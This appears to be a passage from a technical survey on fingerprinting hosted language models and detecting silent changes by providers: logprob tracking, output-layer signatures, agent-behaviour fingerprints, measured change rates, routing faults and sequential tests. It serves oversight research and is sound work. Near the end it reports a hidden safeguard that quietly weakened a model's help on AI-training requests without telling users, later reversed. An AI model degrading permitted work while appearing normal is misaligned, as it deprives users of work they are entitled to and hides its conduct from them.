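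Some retrained models stay close to their originals. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek V3 base, was at a distance of 0.268 to 0.308 from three DeepSeek models. A verifier who had enrolled one of those three and used the equal-error-rate threshold would probably accept Cogito as the same model. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was 0.141 from the open-weight model Qwen3 235B, almost exactly the median distance between two halves of one model's answers. Identical weights or light retraining could produce this result, and the fingerprint is too coarse to show which did.

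Heavier retraining can erase a model's resemblance to its family. Nvidia built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5 from Llama 3.3, but its one-word answers were closer to those of Qwen models, at 0.303, than to those of any Llama model. Bruckner attributes this to extensive post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text. If a provider updated a hosted model this heavily, even a coarse baseline could become outdated, and a verifier looking for the closest match might name the wrong family. Across the survey, the closest match belonged to the correct family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

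Bruckner also deliberately left each model's refusal rate out of the fingerprint, so that changes to a provider's safety systems would not affect the fingerprint. This helps someone recognise a model, but an auditor who certified how the model handles dangerous requests would particularly want to know about such changes.

These comparisons are only indirect evidence of how long a fingerprint lasts. Bruckner warns that verifiers must refresh their references, but measured stability only over a short period and left drift over several months to future work.

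### Training a method to ignore differences

A verifier can also build tolerance into the choice of prompts. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, set out to identify the model inside an application, such as a customer-service chatbot, without knowing its system prompt or temperature. They looked for prompts with two properties:

$$\max_q\;\mathbb{E}\,d\big(M(q),M'(q)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_q\;\mathbb{E}\,d\big(s(M(q)),s'(M(q))\big)$$

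Here *q* is a prompt, *d* is a distance between answers, *M* and *M′* are different models, and *s* and *s′* are two set-ups of the same model. Answers should differ as much as possible between models and as little as possible between set-ups.

The eight prompts Pasquini and colleagues chose include questions about who created the model and requests that it should refuse. Refusals are useful because their wording varies between models but changes little with the system prompt. A small neural network identifies the model from the answers. They trained it on 75 set-ups of each model, which varied the system prompt and temperature. Some set-ups also added retrieved documents or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The network identified 42 models with 95.3% accuracy on set-ups that were not in its training data.

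The weakest result was for Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because the network confused it with closely related models such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it. If a provider fine-tuned Llama 3 70B in a similar way, the network might still identify the model as the original.

LLMmap's tolerance of updates also depends on which models the verifier has enrolled. One version picks the closest match from a list of 42 models, so it may identify an updated model as the original only because nothing on the list is closer. A second version stores a numerical signature for each model, and users can enrol a new model by adding its signature, without retraining the network. It recognised models enrolled this way 81% of the time. Adding the updated model's signature can therefore change the result for an endpoint that has not changed since the previous check.

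Asking a model for its name is an even coarser test. Cai and colleagues asked four open-weight models and their quantised copies identity questions, 500 times each. The answers gave only the family and the developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, so they would stay the same through most updates. They are also easy to fake with a system prompt, and some are wrong even when nobody has faked them. Pasquini and colleagues found that Qwen2 7B sometimes named DeepMind as its creator.

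### Whole answers and small updates

Longer texts contain more evidence than one word, but some changes leave no usable trace in them. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell four open-weight models from copies quantised to 8 bits, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing (50%). In earlier research, the same classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of the same series with 80%. A baseline made from such a classifier would remain valid after quantisation, but it would not alert the customer to the change.

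Retraining leaves more evidence than quantisation, but how much depends on the two models. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on vocabulary, grammar, layout and meaning. Given a single answer, the classifiers distinguished Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B 66.4% of the time. They distinguished one Mistral model from a smaller model distilled from it (trained to imitate it) 99.6% of the time.

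A success rate of 66.4% can be useful because a verifier can combine results from many answers. If the errors were independent and equally common for both versions, a majority vote over 25 answers would be right about 96% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the classifier is right only 50% of the time. The verifier also needs examples from both versions to train the classifier, so it can't prepare one before the update happens.

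Modarres and colleagues also studied what happens when changes accumulate. They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on mathematics problems using LoRA, then added the learned change to the original weights in increasing amounts:

$$W_\alpha=W_0+\alpha\,\Delta W$$

*W*₀ stands for the original weights, Δ*W* for the learned change, and α for the strength of that change, which rose from 0 to 1 in seven steps. As α increased, the classifiers distinguished the adapted model from the original more accurately. They were much less accurate at distinguishing neighbouring steps, and for Llama their accuracy on most of these comparisons stayed close to chance.

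A provider that released each step as a separate update could therefore change a model substantially without any single update standing out. As with logprob tracking, a verifier might detect the total change only if they had kept the original baseline. However, all the steps in this experiment moved the weights in the same direction, while real updates could partly cancel out.

### Signatures in the output layer

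Some signatures ignore changes according to where they occur in the model instead of how large they are. At the end of its calculation, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of *d* numbers called the hidden state, *h*. It multiplies this by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each of the *v* tokens in the vocabulary, to get the logits:

$$z=Wh$$

The vocabulary is usually far larger than the hidden state. In *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Yang and Wu (2024) give the example of Google's Gemma, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. Its logits can therefore vary in at most 2,048 independent directions. *W* determines the subspace these directions span, and a verifier can use that subspace as a signature.

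Suppose a model has only three tokens and a hidden state of one number, and *W* contains 2, 1 and 0 for "blue", "red" and "green". The gap between the logits for blue and red then equals the gap between the logits for red and green, whatever the prompt. Log-probabilities preserve these gaps, so a verifier can check that they are equal without knowing the prompt.

| Situation | Logits for blue, red, green | Blue − red | Red − green | Signature |
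|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, *h* = 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | intact |
| New hidden prompt or retrained earlier layers, *h* = 1.3 | 2.6, 1.3, 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | intact |
| Retrained output layer, 1 becomes 1.1 for "red" | 2, 1.1, 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | altered |

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) use this to infer what kind of update a provider has made. If the log-probabilities for a fixed prompt change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Full fine-tuning changes the subspace too. A LoRA update to the output layer would change it in only a few directions, but the researchers left finding an efficient way to detect this to future work.

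LoRA doesn't always alter the output layer. In the TinyChange benchmark, Chauvin and colleagues applied it only to the attention layers, which would leave this signature intact however much the answers changed. An intact signature therefore shows only that the final matrix is unchanged, and the layers before it may still have changed. The signature could outlast even a large update if that update didn't change the final matrix.

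When training does change the output layer, the signature is extremely sensitive to the change. Finlayson and colleagues compared an output from one checkpoint of Pythia 70M, a small open model, with the subspaces of that checkpoint and others. The output fitted only its own checkpoint's subspace, not those of the checkpoints saved just before and after.

A verifier without the weights has to reconstruct the subspace from many complete sets of log-probabilities. Services return only a few log-probabilities at a time, so Finlayson and colleagues used logit bias, a setting that lets users raise chosen tokens' logits, to bring every token into the returned list. They estimated this would cost $512 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo if the service gave repeatable results and $2,724 if it switched between four sets of values. The verifier would have to pay again after any update that altered the output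 layer. Cai and colleagues consider the method impractical because no well-known provider offers full log-probabilities, and several restricted logit bias after researchers published such techniques.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a stricter version. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a standard size just before the output layer, which places it on a sphere. Multiplying by *W* stretches and rotates that sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. Anyone who knows the ellipse can check whether one complete set of log-probabilities lies on it. This check distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 7B, an open model, from the checkpoint before it.

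Forging this signature is hard because an outsider would first have to work out the ellipse. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the queries would cost over $16 million and the calculation would take thousands of years. But changing the output layer or the returned log-probabilities erases the signature, so a provider can easily lose it in an ordinary update. The researchers decline to call it a fingerprint partly because it isn't robust to modification.

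### Fingerprints of coding agents

Models increasingly work inside coding agents, programs that let a model read and edit files and run tests. The agent program, or harness, controls the model's input and which tools it can use, so a new version of the harness could change a fingerprint even if the model stayed the same.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) identifies models from how they work on three small programming tasks. The tasks test whether a model checks its own edits, how it reacts when a test fails temporarily, and what it does when a test contradicts the instructions. Each task has two variants, and running all six variants once gives one fingerprint sample. The method, LIDAR, turns each sample into 272 measurements, such as how often the model runs tests after its last edit, and finds the enrolled model that fits best.

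The researchers tested 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra, which supports neither logprob tracking nor border inputs. LIDAR identified the right model 91.4% of the time in the agent program OpenCode, 98.9% in OpenHands and 96.3% in mini-swe-agent. LLMmap was right only 45% to 57% of the time in the same programs, although it was designed to be robust to different system prompts, so tolerance of one kind of change evidently doesn't carry over to another.

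Wang and colleagues also tested LIDAR on models that the verifier hadn't enrolled. They enrolled 16 models and tested four others from the same families, which resembles a provider replacing a model with its successor. LIDAR wrongly accepted the four as enrolled models 12% to 15% of the time. It correctly identified and accepted 71% to 76% of samples from enrolled models.

Using a different split of the data that set the threshold lowered false acceptances to 2.5% and correct acceptances to 58.8%, averaged over OpenCode and OpenHands. A verifier with that setting would rarely accept a successor as the enrolled model, but it would fail to confirm an unchanged model about two times in five.

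Wang and colleagues did not test how a new version of an agent program affects enrolment. They used fixed versions throughout (OpenCode 1.19.4, OpenHands SDK 1.58.1 and mini-swe-agent 2.4) and enrolled every model separately in each. The same measurements and settings worked in mini-swe-agent without further tuning, but they still had to record new references there. Upgrading a program would probably have less effect than switching to another, though a release that changed the system prompt or the tools could have a large effect. Until someone tests this, a verifier can't assume that an old baseline remains valid after an upgrade.

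Enrolling a model in one program took 15 samples, or 90 runs, so repeating this for all 24 models would take 2,160 runs. Using nine samples per model would reduce the total to 1,296, and accuracy in OpenCode and OpenHands was nearly the same, at 94.0% instead of 95.1%. The agent program runs on the user's own computer, so the verifier may be able to postpone this work by keeping the enrolled version for audits while developers upgrade. Only the provider can keep an old version of the serving stack.

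## How long does a baseline last, and which changes does it miss?

A baseline lasts until the provider makes a change that the check can detect, so its lifetime depends on the provider and the check's sensitivity. Measuring lifetimes requires monitoring many endpoints for months, which used to be too expensive. Chauvin and colleagues describe an earlier attempt, DailyBench, which ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

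Logprob tracking is cheap enough that Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They collected over 1.7 million responses.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. They tracked some endpoints for longer than others, so they measured tracking time in endpoint-years. One endpoint-year is one endpoint tracked for a year, or two tracked for six months each.

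| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
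| All | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

No provider has confirmed any of these changes. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about the changes they had suspected up to then. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

False alarms are unlikely, because the monitor raised an alarm only for large shifts. But an alarm doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. One of the 37 alarms came from the superficial tokeniser change at Chutes. Two other changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate events is probably closer to 35.

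Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The other three were probably the two at Azure and the one at xAI. If so, and if Azure, xAI and OpenAI served only closed models, open-weight models changed about once per endpoint-year and closed models about once every four endpoint-years. A host can change how it serves an open-weight model even though the published weights stay the same.

### From a rate to a lifetime

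Suppose changes arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that a baseline is still valid after *t* years is then

$$P(\text{still valid}) = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \text{median lifetime} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} \approx \frac{0.693}{\lambda}$$

With the overall rate of 0.86, the median lifetime is about 9.6 months.

| Rate | Median lifetime | Valid after 30 days | After 90 days | After a year |
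|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 a year (upper limit for OpenAI) | 19 months | 97% | 90% | 65% |
| 0.86 a year (all endpoints) | 9.6 months | 93% | 81% | 42% |
| 2.2 a year (Fireworks) | 3.8 months | 83% | 58% | 11% |

The first row uses an upper limit because finding no changes doesn't mean the rate is zero. If OpenAI's endpoints changed 0.43 times a year on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. The limit applies only to the models that Chauvin and colleagues could track, such as the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. No one can repeat the measurement on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't return log-probabilities.

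The Fireworks figure is uncertain too. Nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years are consistent with a rate of about 1.0 to 4.2 changes a year per endpoint, which means a median lifetime of two to eight months.

Anyone who relies on several endpoints will have to replace a baseline sooner than someone who relies on one. At the overall rate, five independent baselines have about a 34% chance of all lasting 90 days.

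### Why these lifetimes are rough

Chauvin and colleagues tracked endpoints for less than three months on average. The 90-day figure is close to the period they observed, but the median of 9.6 months is an extrapolation.

Changes also don't seem to occur at one constant rate. Nebius's endpoint for Hermes 4 405B had three suspected changes between August and October 2025, and Fireworks' endpoint for DeepSeek-V3-0324 had three between June and December. If all 189 endpoints shared the same rate, usually none would have three changes in so short a time.

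Differences between endpoints can make the median misleading. Suppose half of all endpoints never changed and the other half changed 1.73 times a year. The average would still be about 0.86 changes a year, but 59% of baselines would be valid after a year instead of 42%, and the share would never fall below half. A verifier learns more from an endpoint's own history than from the average.

The alarm rule probably makes the lifetimes longer than they would be for a sensitive baseline. It missed every shift with an *S* below 1.0, which would include most small LoRA updates. It also averaged 24 hourly readings, so a two-hour change would have moved the average by only a twelfth of its size.

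The border-input trial used a different rule and found changes more often, with eight in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the endpoint was steady for four days before and after it, so they could not count changes in the first or last four days. Using only the remaining 15 or so days raises the rate to roughly 3.6 a year, which gives a baseline a median lifetime of a little over two months. Eight changes are too few for a precise estimate, and the trial covered mostly cheap endpoints in a period when at least one host was redirecting old models to newer ones.

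### Redirects and retirements

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of changing models, found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Chauvin and colleagues point out that OpenAI had explicitly labelled these as different versions. The study therefore shows how much a model's behavior can change between releases, but not that OpenAI altered a model whose name was supposed to stay fixed.

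The name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 also looks like a fixed version, but Together AI has used it for a different model since January 2026. Together AI's *Deprecations* page lists the replacement, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, as "Same lineage, upgraded version". However, the new model has about twice as many parameters, and Chauvin calls it entirely different.

Together AI redirects a model name to a new model only when it considers the new model an upgrade, for example because it belongs to the same architecture family or behaves very similarly. It doesn't redirect if the architecture changes, if the output style is materially different, or if benchmark results change enough to affect which tasks the model suits. Redirecting to a model with twice as many parameters is hard to reconcile with that last condition.

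Customers get three days' notice of a redirect, so a developer who checked the page once a month would usually miss the notice period. Most fingerprints would detect a replacement this large at the next check, and B3IT did. Customers who rent a dedicated endpoint can still use the original model, so they could keep using an old baseline if they had also recorded it on that endpoint.

Hosts also end baselines by removing models, though Chauvin and colleagues didn't count removals as changes. Together AI lists more than 60 removals from its shared service between January and October 2026, including a few models that don't generate text. It removed DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 on 22 October, less than three months after the 31 July release date that the name suggests. Nebius retired more than a dozen models on one day in November 2025. Requests for a retired Nebius model return an error, so users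 at least know that the baseline is no longer useful.

A provider can remove a model soon after redirecting requests to it. Together AI redirected requests for DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January 2026, then removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from the shared service on 14 May. A verifier who recorded a new baseline right after the redirect could have used it for less than four months.

### Changes that appear later in an answer

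Logprob tracking and B3IT use only the first token of an answer, so a provider can change the rest without affecting either check. For example, it could shorten answers by raising the logit of the token that ends them. Suppose that token normally has a 0.5% chance of being chosen at each step, so the average answer is 200 tokens long. Raising its logit by 0.34 increases the chance to about 0.7% and cuts the average to 143 tokens.

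At the first token after "x", the model might have only a 0.01% chance of ending its answer. The same change would raise that chance to 0.014% and lower every other token's log-probability by 0.00004. The ending token would probably not be among the 20 that the service returns. Logprob tracking would therefore miss the change, but a verifier could easily find it by recording the lengths of a few hundred ordinary answers.

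Chauvin and colleagues argue that such changes are rare because most realistic changes alter the model's parameters. Anthropic's account of its faults in August and September 2025 describes another way an error can appear late in an answer. A misconfiguration on its TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked a question in English got a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the reply, and some got obvious syntax errors in code.

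The fault affected Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. Anthropic doesn't say how often it occurred, but if it affected one token in 20,000, a 1,000-token answer would have had about a 5% chance of containing an error. At that rate, a monitor that requested one token an hour would have had about a 1% chance of encountering an error in those nine days. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process, and an outsider could run similar tests on long answers.

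### Faults that affected only some requests

The routing error described earlier sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error lasted about a month on Anthropic's own service. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. A baseline recorded through Google Cloud would almost certainly have stayed valid while many of Anthropic's direct customers received worse answers.

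For a fixed probe, the difficulty is that correctly routed requests hide the wrong ones. Suppose the normal servers gave a certain one-word answer 60% of the time and the wrong servers gave it 50% of the time. The following figures use the earlier formula for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection:

| Share of requests misrouted | Overall share of the answer | Answers needed per side |
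|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (at first) | 59.92% | about 5.9 million |
| 16% (worst hour) | 58.4% | about 15,000 |
| 100% (one user sent only to wrong servers) | 50% | about 384 |

A verifier would almost certainly have missed the error at first, and would probably have missed it even in the worst hour. The last row matters because routing was sticky, so an unlucky verifier might have found a large difference while others found none.

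Anthropic also found a fault in how its TPU servers chose the next token. An operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens sometimes dropped the most probable one, but only for certain batch sizes and model settings. Whether it failed also depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it could have affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests.

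A simple text probe could have detected this fault better than a precise comparison of log-probabilities, which might not have changed at all because the fault affected only the choice of token. If a model nearly always answers 42 when asked for a random number, a fault that drops its most probable token produces an obviously different answer. However, a verifier would need to send the request while the fault was active, and can't control the batch size.

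Even the repair could have affected a baseline that relied on very rare answers. Claude samples only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of typically 99% or 99.9%. Anthropic warned that the corrected operation might include or exclude slightly different tokens near that limit.

Anthropic had far better access than any outside verifier but still took weeks to find these faults. Its evaluations didn't capture the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In response, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

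### Changes in the product around the model

A verifier who monitors a model through its API can also miss a change in an application that uses the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic states that the API was not affected, so a verifier who sent probes directly to the API should have found no change.

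On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. It explained the change in an in-product message, then reversed it on 7 April after users complained. A simple probe sent through Claude Code, such as a request to name a colour, might have missed the change because it takes little reasoning at either setting. Response times and token counts on harder tasks would have been more informative. A verifier who always set the effort explicitly would have kept the baseline valid but missed the change that affected most users.

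A fault introduced on 26 March affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but the program kept deleting it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Probes that each started a new session could not have triggered the fault. To find it, a verifier would have had to begin a task, wait over an hour, continue for several turns, and check whether the model still acted on its earlier reasoning.

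From 16 to 20 April, Claude's system prompt included an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail, and to write even less between tool calls. A one-word answer to a probe would not have reached either limit, though the instruction might have shifted it slightly. The more important effect was on coding.

Anthropic's usual tests showed no decline before release. In a broader set of tests run later, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored 3% lower on one evaluation. If that meant a fall from 80% to 77%, a verifier would need about 2,900 tasks for the baseline and 2,900 for the later comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

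xAI has had similar problems with Grok on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which users there received a version with a modified system prompt. xAI attributed two to rogue employees and one to a bad update. If the change affected only the version on X, a probe sent to xAI's API would not have detected it.

### Routing that depends on the request

The routing error in 2025 sent ordinary requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic deliberately treats some requests to Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, differently according to their content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, a model for a small group of trusted partners, but with additional safeguards. Classifiers screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development, and for attempts to copy the model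 by distillation.

Anthropic's apps send flagged Fable requests to an Opus model instead (Opus 4.8 at release) and notify the user. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason. Developers can choose automatic fallback to another model, and the response then records the fallback. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's early finding that at least 95% of Fable sessions used only Fable's responses.

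A verifier who asked Fable 5 only for colours, numbers or the continuation of "x" would not normally trigger these classifiers. The fingerprint could remain stable indefinitely while requests about cybersecurity went to another model. Repeating these probes doesn't help, because the routing depends on the subject of the request.

Benchmark results depend on the subject in the same way. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests software engineering, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Mythos scored 88% and Fable scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggering a safeguard and continuing with Opus 4.8. An auditor who used only SWE-bench Pro could easily have concluded that both models' customers were getting the same service.

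Users can read about these fallbacks in the response, so they don't need a fingerprint to find them. But Anthropic originally hid its safeguard for frontier AI development. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the first version of the system card, which described limiting Claude's effectiveness on requests such as building large-scale training systems, without switching models or telling the user. The methods could include changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, or lightweight fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

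A harmless probe would not have revealed the hidden safeguard. Even with probes about training systems, a change check would have recorded the weakened answers as normal, because the safeguard was active from the day of release. An identity check would have required access to the same model without the safeguard, which ordinary customers didn't have.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The company explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, so they must be robust. Hiding the safeguard had let Anthropic target it more narrowly and release the model sooner. It had also made the safeguard harder for attackers to study and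 made it harder for customers to verify what they were getting. The public learned about the safeguard because Anthropic had described it in a 319-page system card.

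## When should a fingerprint be enrolled again, and against which reference?

After a failed check, the verifier can keep the old baseline and treat the endpoint as suspect, or accept its current behavior and record a new baseline. Recording a new one too readily can make a fault or a swapped model the standard for every later check, so the verifier should first try to find the cause of the mismatch.

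### Looking for the cause

A mismatch can come from a change in the weights, tokeniser, system prompt, inference engine or hardware, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend logprob tracking as a cheap trigger for closer investigation.

Log-probabilities sometimes help identify the cause of a change. In the Chutes case described earlier, the cause was probably the tokeniser, because new weights would almost certainly have changed the probabilities as well as the tokens. A verifier with only the text would have seen new answers and could easily have suspected a new model.

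In another case, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025. Leshin and colleagues report that Parasail confirmed it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The fingerprint contained no sign that hardware was the cause.

A changed system prompt or setting can look just like a changed model. Miao and colleagues altered the set-ups of four models in up to 26 ways, without changing the models themselves, and ran 100 audits for each combination. An unaltered set-up should pass about 95 of the 100. Under each minor alteration, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 audits, while the other three models often failed. When the alteration set the style or format of the answer, DeepSeek Flash passed at most one. But Claude and DeepSeek each passed all 100 audits under some of the largest alterations, so a pass doesn't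 prove that the set-up is the same.

A verifier who suspects a swapped model can compare the new answers with stored fingerprints of other models. In Miao and colleagues' simulations, the best fit among 15 candidates was correct 98% of the time with only five answers to each of the five probes. But this method always returns a candidate, even if the cause is a hidden prompt or the substitute is not on the list, so the verifier should also run the ordinary test against the best candidate. If the answers fail that test too, none of the stored models explains them.

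For an open-weight model, other hosts offer a useful comparison. Leshin and colleagues measure how far each host's answers are from the pooled answers of all the others, then divide by the median host's distance. If one host's ratio jumps, the cause is probably at that host. If the ratios of several hosts jump one after another, those hosts may be adopting a new version of the model.

The following patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it:

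| Observation | Likelier cause |
|---|---|
| Same log-probabilities, different tokens | New tokeniser |
| Higher input-token count for the same probe | Longer hidden prompt or new tokeniser |
| Several models at one host change together | New engine or hardware |
| One model changes at several hosts in turn | New weights |
| Answers match another model's stored fingerprint | Substitution or redirect |

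Several causes can also overlap. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic as explaining that its three faults in 2025 produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so users' reports did not point to a single cause.

### How Stability Monitor compares two fingerprints

Stability Monitor is not designed to identify the cause. Each fingerprint uses 800 requests, which repeat a fixed set of prompts many times. According to the conference version by Leshin and colleagues, the system keeps only the first token of each visible answer and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is typically similar for related tokens. A fingerprint usually takes about ten minutes, but it can take several hours if rate limits are strict or replies are slow.

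For each prompt, the system computes the energy distance between the old and new embeddings:

$$E = 2\,\overline{d}_{\text{old, new}} - \overline{d}_{\text{old, old}} - \overline{d}_{\text{new, new}}$$

The terms are average distances between pairs of answers. The formula closely resembles the maximum mean discrepancy in model equality testing, but it uses distances instead of similarities, so the signs are reversed. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers whose embeddings are 1 apart, and their shares move from 60/40 to 50/50. The average distance is 0.5 between an old answer and a new one, 0.48 between two old answers, and 0.5 between two new answers, so the energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0.48 − 0.5 = 0.02. If the shares had stayed the same, it would be zero apart from sampling error.

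The system adds up the energy distances for all prompts. A permutation test, like the one in logprob tracking, then gives a p-value by shuffling the old and new answers within each prompt.

### Why repeated tests need a correction

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year if it ran every hour on an endpoint that never changed, and about 18 if it ran daily. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a trap for anyone who monitors a deployed model, because an ordinary test that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm.

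*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured the same effect in simulated leaderboards of six models. Two ordinary methods produced false statements about the ranking in 3.3% and 3.6% of runs when the researchers applied them once, and in 30% and 51% when they recalculated the rankings at 200 points as results came in. A method designed for repeated looks produced false statements in 1.6% of runs.

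The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For a year of hourly tests, a p-value would have to be below 0.0000057 to raise an alarm. But with ten readings per side, the permutation test in logprob tracking can't produce a p-value below 0.0000108, so the monitor would never raise one. The verifier would need at least 11 readings per side and would have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

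Leshin and colleagues use e-values instead, which don't require a planned end date. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, define an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Here, the hypothesis is that the endpoint hasn't changed. An e-value is like the payoff from a one-dollar bet against that hypothesis. If the verifier reinvests everything after each check, the total is the product of the e-values, and

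$$M_t = e_1 \times e_2 \times \dots \times e_t, \qquad P\!\left(M_t \text{ ever reaches } \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

Here α is the chance of at least one false alarm across all checks. When α is 5%, the alarm level is 20, as in Richter and colleagues' betting test.

*E-values* (2019) describes calibrators, which are functions that turn p-values into e-values. One simple calibrator is

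$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

A p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, so one borderline result does not raise an alarm. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.71, which reduces the total. Several individually unremarkable results can together raise an alarm. For example, eighteen p-values of 0.175 give a total of about 25, which is enough.

Multiplying e-values is valid only if each one is still fair given all the earlier results, which is hard to guarantee when every check uses the same baseline. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) works out the effect exactly. Suppose a baseline contains nine log-probability readings. A new reading from an unchanged endpoint has a one in ten chance of being higher than all nine. If it is, the baseline readings may all have been low by chance, so the next reading has a two in eleven chance of exceeding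 all nine as well. The chance that five new readings in a row are all higher than the baseline is one in 2,002. A verifier who treated the checks as independent would calculate one in 100,000 and overstate the evidence by a factor of about fifty.

Kuang and Xia correct for this by using the right probability at each step. They also prove that, with a baseline of fixed size, no method that works for every kind of distribution can exceed a certain detection rate, however long it runs. A verifier therefore can't always make up for a small baseline by monitoring for longer.

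A long period without changes can also delay detection of a later one. With the calibrator above, 100 checks of an unchanged endpoint would typically reduce the total to a few billionths, and a later change would have to raise it from there to 20. Farran avoids this by adding a small new stake before each check. The stake added before the hundredth check is about 0.0001, so the total has to grow much less to reach 20.

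Leshin and colleagues don't give the formula they use to combine p-values, so it's unclear how well their monitor handles these two difficulties. Any monitor also has to balance false alarms against delay in detecting changes, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If the test restarts after each new baseline, each restart carries a new 5% risk of a false alarm. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) instead limit how often false alarms occur. A verifier could aim for an average of at most one false alarm per 10,000 checks, or about one every 14 months with hourly checks.

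### What Stability Monitor found

To validate the system, Leshin and colleagues hosted models on their own endpoint, recorded a fingerprint every hour, and made one change at a time:

| Change | Fingerprints until the alarm |
|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to Qwen3 0.6B | 1 |
| Engine from vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B from BF16 to 8-bit integers | 1 |
| Temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

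Detecting the quantised model at once is a good result, since Cai and colleagues' text classifiers did no better than chance at recognising 8-bit models from single answers. Stability Monitor has an easier task, though, because it compares hundreds of answers given to fixed prompts.

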